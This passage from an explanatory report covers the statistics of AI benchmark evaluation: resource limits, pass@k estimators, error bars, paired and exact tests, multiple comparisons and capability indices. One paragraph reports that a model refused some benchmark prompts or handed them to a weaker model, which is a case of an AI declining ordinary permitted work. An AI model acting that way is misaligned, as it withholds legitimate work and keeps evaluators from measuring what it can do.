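A coding agent also needs a computer where it can install software and run tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much the size of that computer affects scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic had noticed that its results didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors.

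Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system reserved exactly that amount and shut down any container that went over it, even for a moment. The official leaderboard used a system that allowed brief spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from the strict limits (1×) to no limits. It kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. These are the three settings for which it gives error rates:

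| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1×, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| 3× | 2.1% | about +2 points, within chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Between 1× and 3×, the error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the score barely changed. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't approaching a correct solution. Between 3× and no limit, the error rate fell by only 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost four. Even if every crash avoided here became a success, more than two points of that rise must have come from tasks becoming easier. Removing crashes therefore accounts for at most about 3.6 points of the six-point total rise, and probably less.

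Extra memory can make a problem easier. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which works if there is enough memory. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves and need far less memory. A strict limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, while a generous one also rewards those that rely on large packages.

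The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models, though its size varied. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of resources and setting a separate, higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. It advises scepticism about leads of less than three points until evaluators disclose and match their settings.

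Terminal-Bench used this method for version 4.0. Its team ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then chose limits that didn't affect the results. The team also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach.

Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. Switching on a setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but the evaluators had not done so. Generous machine limits can't remove every effect of the setup, and they reduce how much speed and efficiency affect the score.

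### How much evaluators disclose

Readers can't judge any of these effects unless evaluators publish their settings. Angulo and colleagues' audit also checked how 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluation reports described their inference budgets. A description counted as complete only if it named the harness and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the attempts were combined into one result. Only 13% of the documents gave a complete description, although 92% gave at least some of these details.

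The 13% figure is uncertain because the two people coding the documents often disagreed. They gave this item the same code in only 48% of the 29 documents used to measure agreement. Their kappa was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement was about whether a document had identified its harness clearly enough. One of the researchers settled the disputed cases, and a different person might have reached a different percentage. The low agreement also suggests that many descriptions are too vague for someone else to repeat the test.

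*Position* (2026) proposes that leaderboards require each submission to state the model, harness version, exact environment and dataset version. This would be easy to enforce, because leaderboard operators can reject incomplete submissions. Including these details in system cards is harder, since the cards often cover dozens of tests in limited space.

In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to running automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three groups of voluntary practices: defining what an evaluation is for and choosing benchmarks to match, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A best-practice document from the international network NAAIMES (2026) refers readers to the draft, among other sources, for more on designing harnesses and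 configuring agents' environments.

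## Turning runs into a score with an error bar

Even with every setting fixed, a model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. So evaluators have to decide how many attempts to run and how to combine them, and estimate how much of the result could be luck.

### Ways to combine attempts

Suppose a model attempts an item ten times and succeeds three times. The common metrics turn this record into very different numbers:

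| Metric | What it estimates | Result for this item |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | Whether one try succeeds | 0 or 1, depending on the try |
| Average over attempts | How often one try succeeds | 30% |
| Pass@2 | The chance that at least one of two tries succeeds | 53.3% |
| All two correct (pass^2) | The chance that both tries succeed | 6.7% |
| Majority vote | Whether the most common answer is right | 0 or 1, depending on the wrong answers |

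The benchmark's score is the average of these results over all items. A single attempt per item and the average of ten attempts both estimate pass@1, but the average varies less by chance.

If three of ten sampled answers are right, a majority vote picks the right answer when the seven wrong ones all differ, but a wrong answer when four of them agree. Voting suits numerical answers better than programs, which rarely match exactly. Sida Wang points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) that voting changes the expected score, whereas averaging only measures the same score more precisely.

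The all-correct metric matters to someone who wants to rely on a model without checking its work, and it can't be calculated from the average. A model that always solves half the items and never solves the rest scores 50% on average, on pass@2 and on pass^2. A model with a 50% chance of solving each item on every attempt also averages 50%, but its pass@2 is 75% and its pass^2 is 25%.

Real models fall in between. An early coding agent described in *SWE-agent* (2024) scored between 17.3% and 18.7% on each of six runs, and solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. With the same 18% chance on every task, it would have solved about 70% at least once. The agent must have had almost no chance on most tasks and a fair chance on the rest.

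### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator could measure pass@2 by making two attempts at each item, but if ten attempts are available, it is better to use them all. Chen and colleagues do this by considering every possible group of k attempts. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. If c of the n attempts succeeded, then C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) groups contain only failures, so the share with at least one success is

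pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Ten attempts form 45 pairs, and the seven failures form 21 of them. The pass@2 estimate is therefore 1 − 21/45, or 53.3%. Three of the 45 pairs contain only successes, so the pass^2 estimate is 3/45, or 6.7%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts in any given group fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The expected fraction of groups in which every attempt fails is therefore also (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the estimator's expected value is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, the true pass@k.

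Putting the observed success rate into that last expression would give 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 51%, here, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives too low an answer on average. Suppose an evaluator makes two attempts at an item that the model solves half the time, so the true pass@2 is 75%. The shortcut gives 0% after no successes, 75% after one and 100% after two, which averages 62.5%. The unbiased estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%. The shortcut's underestimate shrinks with more attempts, so a model could appear better just because the evaluator sampled it more often.

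In the formula, n must also be the number of independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases instead, because a program run on ten tests is still only one attempt.

### When pass@k is a fair measure

Using pass@k means assuming that someone can always pick out a correct attempt if there is one. This is reasonable when checking is easy and reliable, as it is for the Lean proofs in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Failed attempts cost money, but the user still gets a proof if one attempt succeeds.

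Without a reliable check, a user with k answers may not know which to believe. Chen and colleagues measured how much a check helps using Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when they used the hidden tests to pick from a hundred attempts. When they instead picked the function with the highest average log probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of the extra attempts depended on having the tests.

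Guessing makes the problem worse. Random guesses on a four-option test score 25% on pass@1 but 94% on pass@10.

A score therefore means little without its k. In spring 2026, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten times on Tier 4 of FrontierMath and reported a pass@10 of 38%. The more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro got the same 38% from a single run.

### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar items. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. For a score p on n items, each marked 0 or 1 once, the standard error is

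SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. If someone repeated the test many times with new items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's average on the pool.

Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model that solves 34 of them scores 82.9%, with a standard error of 5.9 points and an interval of ± 11.5 points, or roughly 71% to 94%. A score of 89% on the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 has an interval of only ± 3.6 points.

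The imaginary pool makes sense for FrontierMath, since experts could write another 41 problems to the same brief. It makes less sense for famous open problems, because people care about those particular problems. For those, Wang says, only the randomness of the model's answers matters.

### Chance in the items and in the answers

Miller divides the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

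Variance of the score = (Var(x) + E[σ<sup>2</sup>]) / n

Here x is the model's chance of solving an item, and Var(x) measures how much that chance varies between items. E[σ<sup>2</sup>] is the variance of the marks over repeated attempts at the same item, averaged across items. Making K attempts at each item divides E[σ<sup>2</sup>] by K but leaves Var(x) unchanged.

If the model's chances of solving each item are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ<sup>2</sup>] is 1/6. Averaging four attempts per item instead of one halves the variance of the score, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

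Treating ten attempts at each of 41 problems as 410 separate problems would be wrong. It would shrink the interval for a score of 82.9% from ± 11.5 points to ± 3.6, even if the model gave the same answer to each problem every time, so that the extra attempts added no information.

Lowering the temperature to 0 is not a good way to remove the randomness either. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, a model that is right 60% of the time on one item and 40% on another would then always get the first right and the second wrong. The variation between attempts becomes variation between items, which extra attempts can't reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

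### Differences between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding scores vary between repeated runs of the same setup. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This produced 60,000 *trajectories*, or records of an agent's work on a task.

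Across ten runs of each combination, the highest and lowest scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The range is larger because it compares the luckiest run with the unluckiest, but it shows what a developer could gain by publishing only its best run. In one combination, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% and scored 26.4% on its best run.

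Setting the temperature to 0 didn't eliminate the variation, because rounding errors on the server can still change which token has the highest probability. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. In one run, it then searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. For the model DeepSWE-preview in one harness, temperature 0 left the standard deviation at 1.0 points but cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, which supports Miller's advice.

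Repeated runs also showed how consistent the agents were. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the other harness. It solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% in all five.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, when the standard deviation between runs is a typical 1.5 points, an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. The best current models would need fewer runs, because their results can vary on only a few tasks. A model that averages 95% on 500 tasks can't have a run-to-run standard deviation of more than about one point.

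Wang objects to using only the variation between runs as an error bar, because every run uses the same items. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored 34.4% on 500 tasks, which gives a full standard error of 2.1 points for one run. Variation between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, accounts for half of the variance, and the choice of tasks accounts for the other half. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points, but no number of runs would bring it below 1.5. Nine runs can therefore show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks without showing that it would be better on another 500.

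### Items that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that the items are independent. If several items share a source, a model that struggles with one will often struggle with the others, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which add a term for how closely the marks within each group agree. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this tripled the standard error.

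Mathematics and coding benchmarks also contain groups of related problems. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small Qwen model on GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to generate altered school problems. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The ordinary 95% intervals were about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

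A standard formula from survey research explains most of this. If each group has m items and the correlation between marks in the same group is ρ, grouping multiplies the variance by about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten problems per template and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the variance is 7.7 times as large, so the 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. Qiu measured a larger increase, partly because the 100-template samples included much of the available pool and so varied unusually little.

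SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from only 12 projects, but the correlation there is much weaker, typically about 0.03. The standard deviation was 7.1 points when Qiu drew 40 tasks at random and 9.0 when all 40 came from two projects. Grouping therefore reduces precision only slightly when a benchmark has a few tasks from each of many projects.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second model solves 28 of the same 41 problems, or 68.3%. The first model leads by 14.6 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives the lead a standard error of

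√(5.9<sup>2</sup> + 7.3<sup>2</sup>) = 9.3 points.

The lead is 1.57 times its standard error, a ratio called z. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. That threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, meaning that two equally good models would differ by at least 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time.

Miller recommends a *paired* comparison, which uses the difference between the models' marks on each item. If both models find the same problems hard, that shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose the models' results overlap like this:

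| | Second model solved it | Second model failed |
|---|---|---|
| First model solved it | 26 | 8 |
| First model failed | 2 | 5 |

The differences are +1 on eight problems, −1 on two and 0 on the other 31. The standard error of their average is 7.5 points, so z rises to about 1.96 and the lead is barely significant.

Pairing helps most when combined with repeated attempts. For two typical models that score around 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of single attempts needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. The combination works well because, for most pairs of models, randomness in the models' answers contributes more to the uncertainty than the choice of problems does.

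Readers often have only the published totals, which aren't enough to calculate the paired standard error of the gap between two models. Wang found that on many benchmarks, when two models have similar scores, this error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If two models each score about 80% on 500 tasks with one attempt per task, a gap of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance.

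### When the normal approximation fails

The lead of 34 to 28 is significant only if the usual formulas are accurate. They rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent marks roughly follows a normal distribution. That approximation is poor with 41 problems, and only ten on which the models differ.

An exact version of *McNemar's test* avoids it by using only those ten problems. If the models were equally good, each of the ten would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of eight or more heads in ten tosses is 56/1,024. Doubling this to include an equally lopsided result the other way gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is not significant. *evalci*, a software library for comparing models (Chandrahas, 2026), uses this exact test when two models' results differ on fewer than 25 items.

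The totals alone don't determine the p-value. If the first model had solved every problem the second did plus six more, the totals would still be 34 and 28, but the exact p-value would be 0.03.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the central limit theorem to calculate error bars for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. In simulations with 100 items, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed marks, had the same problem.

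The normal formula fails most obviously when a model gets everything right. According to LLM Reference, a site that tracks published scores, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the private Tier 4 problems in a run that Epoch AI began on 29 September 2026. The formula gives this score a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail a problem of this kind.

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval* or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval includes every true success rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. It runs from 91% to 100% for 41 out of 41, and from 69% to 91% for 34 out of 41, compared with 71% to 94% for the normal interval on the latter score. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is another option, but it tends to be wider than necessary.

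A Bayesian interval combines the test results with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. They also draw the true rates from this prior in their main simulations, which favours their method. But when they drew the rates differently, the Bayesian intervals were still generally at least as reliable as the normal ones.

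Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one model is better. In the example with ten differing problems, suppose we start by treating every value of the first model's true share of wins as equally likely. After it wins eight of the ten, the probability that its true share is above half is about 97%. The first model is therefore probably better, although the evidence is weaker than the normal approximation suggests. The p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the models are equally good.

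The choice of significance test matters for real results too. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, and 25% of the 28 that OpenAI could see. The normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the gap, but Fisher's exact test, which suits two separate sets of items, gives about 0.07. Epoch AI reported the difference as not statistically significant.

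### How many items a comparison needs

The *power* of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference δ between models A and B:

n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)<sup>2</sup> × (ω<sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup>/K<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>/K<sub>B</sub>) / δ<sup>2</sup>

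For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. The term ω<sup>2</sup> measures how much the difference between the models' chances of success varies from item to item. The σ<sup>2</sup> terms measure the randomness of each model's answers, and each K is the number of attempts the corresponding model makes per item.

Because δ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many items. In Miller's example, ω<sup>2</sup> is 1/9 and the answers have no randomness, so detecting a three-point difference takes 969 items. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But if each σ<sup>2</sup> is 1/6, as in the earlier example, and each model gets one attempt per item, detecting the same difference takes nearly 3,900 items. Ten attempts per item reduce this to about 1,260.

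Few evaluators can afford a thousand research-level mathematics problems, so they often have to accept lower precision. With 198 items and the same assumptions, attempting each item ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8. With 41 problems, and differences as variable as those between the two models above, a single run has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap only if the gap is at least about 21 points.

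### Comparing many models

A leaderboard lets readers compare every pair of models, which creates more opportunities for false positives. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive in 19% of simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the six tests had been independent, but tests that share a model tend to produce false positives together.

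One solution is to start with a single test of whether the models differ at all. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) does this by comparing the variation between models with the variation left over after accounting for each question's difficulty. Its false-positive rate in the simulations was 5.2%. If the result is significant, the evaluator then compares pairs of models using a stricter threshold.

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *Holm's* method applies this stricter threshold to the smallest p-value, a slightly looser one to the next smallest, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. Holm's method protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni does and can detect more real differences.

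Mandujano Reyes applied these methods to six older open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Under another reasonable statistical model, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Such a borderline result shouldn't be treated as firm proof under one method and no evidence under the other.

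Even large benchmarks don't always separate models that rank next to each other. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After correction for making all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Each of the three would have been significant if tested alone. Chandrahas had only total scores and so could not run a paired, question-by-question analysis, which might have confirmed more of the gaps.

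A correction for multiple comparisons should cover all the comparisons someone makes. A buyer who chose two models before seeing any results needs only one test, but someone who searches a leaderboard for the most impressive gap has in effect compared every pair of models, even if they report only one comparison.

### What an error bar leaves out

These methods all measure chance variation, so they can't correct a score that is consistently too high or too low. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's original Tier 4 score ran from about 22% to 49%, far below the 72.5% the model scored after Epoch AI corrected the faulty problems. The interval was calculated as if the faulty answers were correct.

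Contamination can make an error bar smaller. Suppose the model that solved 34 of 41 problems had also memorised the answers to four of the problems it couldn't solve. Its score would rise to 92.7%, and its interval would shrink from ± 11.5 points to ± 8.0, because marks vary less when the score is close to 100%.

Test conditions, such as a container with too little memory, can also shift a score in the same direction on every run. Evaluators can include some of this uncertainty in the error bar by deliberately varying the setup. Wang counts prompt wording, model settings and the answer extraction method as further sources of variation that evaluators can measure this way. The error bar would be wider, but it would better show how much the score might change if someone else ran the benchmark.

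## Comparing scores across models, evaluators and benchmarks

Readers usually meet benchmark scores side by side, in a table that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, is typical. These are some of its results in mathematics, reasoning and coding:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
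|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 73.2% | |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 63.6% | |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 69.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 56.3% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 43.6% |
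| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index 1.4 | 67.0 | | 67.2 | 68.1 | 61.2 |

### Reading the table closely

OpenAI ran its own models, either in its research environment or through its API. It doesn't say who ran the other companies' models on these benchmarks, or how many attempts any model had. The FrontierMath scores correspond to whole numbers of the 41 private Tier 4 problems (40 for Astra, 36 for each Fable model and 30 for Opus 5), as they would if each model had one attempt per problem. Fable 5's score matches the 88% that Epoch AI had published, so OpenAI probably took it from there.

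Astra failed one problem and Fable 5.1 failed five, a difference that isn't statistically significant. If Fable 5.1 also failed the problem that Astra failed, the models differ on four problems, all in Astra's favour, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125. If Fable 5.1 solved that problem, the models differ on six, five of them in Astra's favour, and the p-value is 0.22.

OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra beats Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, on every coding row where both have a score. But the older Fable 5 scores slightly higher than Astra on both FrontierCode rows, and Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on DeepSWE is equivalent to only about a third of one task.

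Fable 5.1 has no score in the last row. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 led that index with 70, compared with 67 for Astra. OpenAI may not have had the figure in time, but without it the table leaves out the only coding comparison here that Astra loses to Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis ran Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, so its index compares each company's model and harness together.

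On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message, based on one it uses in Codex, with instructions to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and aim for "clean, mergeable code". FrontierCode grades these qualities. OpenAI says it didn't optimise the message for the benchmark, but it mentions the message only for Astra, so the other models may not have received it.

Each score is also the best that the model achieved at any effort level, so a user who picks one setting may not get all of these results. Taking the maximum also favors lucky runs. If five effort levels are equally good and each run's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five runs will be about 1.7 points too high on average, which is more than several of the gaps in the table.

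Even a single row of a score table can mix sources. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at the command line, OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 30.0% and Fable 5.1 at 52.6%. According to the software company Vellum, the Opus 5 figure matches the public leaderboard, while the Fable 5.1 figure matches Anthropic's launch table, which lists Opus 5 at 29.0%. The one-point difference is trivial here because Fable 5.1 is far ahead, but it would matter in a close comparison.

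### Developers' scores and outside scores

To test whether developers exaggerate their scores, Epoch AI compared published results on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, with its own runs of the same models. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, and all eight models were released between 2023 and 2025. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. The largest was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta published 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67.0%.

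For one of the eight, Mistral Large, the published score came from a third party. Developers reported higher scores than Epoch AI found for six of the other seven, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. The significance test was too lenient to rule out a small bias, because Epoch AI's standard errors of two to three points mostly reflect the choice of questions, and both sides used the same 198 questions. Still, a bias of about one point would rarely change a reader's opinion of a model.

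Larger disagreements occur on this benchmark. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but couldn't identify which ones because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

Epoch AI warns that the agreement on GPQA may not extend to other benchmarks. Coding agents' scores, for instance, also depend on the harness and the machine. The harness can make a large difference. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns to act in unfamiliar environments, OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the benchmark's operator recorded that score with an adapter for OpenAI's API, but only 62.7% in its standard harness. OpenAI says its setup changes two settings to match real use better. Both scores are genuine,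 but only the lower one is comparable with other models' scores in the standard harness.

An outside evaluator may also be unable to test the model a developer describes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score reported for Fable 5 would have partly or wholly measured Opus 4.8. Such a score would fairly measure what customers got, but not what Fable 5 could do.

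### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No evaluator runs every model on every benchmark, and old benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed to address both problems by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks, linking them through models tested on more than one.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

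expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but over a narrower range.

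*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes scores as rising roughly in a straight line with capability, except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard for the model. The formula is a smoothed version of this relationship. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using a model's release date, developer or computing power.

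### Two models with one benchmark in common

Suppose two models have these results:

| | Easy benchmark | Shared benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | |
| Model B | | 80% | 30% |

Averaging the available scores gives model A 75% and model B 55%, although B scored higher in the only direct comparison. B's average is lower because it includes a harder test.

To apply the formula, suppose that other models' results have already shown that the shared benchmark has a difficulty of 150, and that all three slopes are 0.2. Solving for capability gives

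C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α,

where p is the score and the logarithm is called the *log-odds*. A's 60% puts it at 152.0, and B's 80% puts it at 156.9. The same equation then locates the other two benchmarks. A scored 90% on the easy one, so its difficulty must be about 141.0. B scored 30% on the hard one, so its difficulty must be about 161.2. We can now predict that A would score about 14% on the hard benchmark.

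All of these links pass through one benchmark, so an error there spreads to the other estimates. If leaked answers had raised B's score on it from 70% to 80%, removing them would lower both B's estimated capability and the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty by 2.7 points. A's predicted score on the hard benchmark would then rise from 14% to 22%, even though A had not changed. To reduce this risk, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, fall between 10% and 90%.

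Developers can also bias an index by publishing only their best results. Epoch AI counters this by using scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which report poor results as well as good ones.

### Current values and their uncertainty

The scale is arbitrary, like the choice of zero on a thermometer. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% credible interval, a range that should contain its true position with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. These are some values from Epoch AI's analysis of the trend:

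| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The intervals for the three newer models are about six points wide, equivalent to five months of progress at that rate, so the order of these models is uncertain.

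Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026. Its uncertainty interval is probably at least as wide as Fable 5's, because fewer benchmarks are still difficult for the strongest models, and intervals tend to widen for models far from the two reference models, whose scores have no uncertainty by definition.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether one model is better, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty can move several models' scores in the same direction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a Bayesian method that lets Epoch AI compare two models directly. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the whole index, so a comparison should use scores from the same update.

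The formula assumes that ten points represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. A different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others without changing the order of the models. Any claim about whether progress is speeding up therefore depends more on this assumption than the ranking does.

### Weighted averages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. The firm runs a fixed set of tests on each model and takes a weighted average of the results. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the nine tests in version 4.1.1, which include Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, as well as tests of customer support and office work. Running all nine on Astra cost $3,013.

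Using the same tests for every model avoids having to estimate missing results, but someone has to choose the tests and weights. In OpenAI's launch table, two weightings of the same two tests put different models first, and neither weighting is wrong. Averaging FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam equally gives Astra 77.4% and Fable 5.1 76.4%. If FrontierMath counts for 40% and the exam for 60%, Fable 5.1 leads by 74.1% to 73.4%.

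Astra ranked differently on the two indices. Artificial Analysis gave it 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. The rankings probably differ because none of Artificial Analysis's nine tests is purely about mathematics, where Astra is strongest. Astra also did worse than Sol on several of the nine, including the tests of office work and customer support.

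### MathArena's expected performance

MathArena's overall score combines both approaches. Dekoninck and colleagues average a model's actual results on the current questions with predicted results for any questions it hasn't attempted. The predictions come from their statistical model, which resembles the ECI's. DeepSeek V4.1, for example, has no result on ArXivLean, the test of formal proofs. It averages about 46% on the other two benchmarks, but its overall score is 40.5%, which implies a predicted score of roughly 9% on ArXivLean. Without that prediction, the overall score would probably overstate DeepSeek's ability, because ArXivLean is the hardest benchmark.

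The published scores are consistent with an average that weights every question equally. ArXivLean supplies 53 of the 373 current questions, so formal proofs make up about 14% of the total. On this average, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 75.3%, a lead of 5.3 points. If the three benchmarks counted equally, the lead would shrink to about 1.6 points, because Opus is better at formal proofs. MathArena's weighting keeps one small benchmark from dominating the total, but the separate ArXivLean score is more useful to a reader who mainly wants Lean proofs.

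### METR's time horizon

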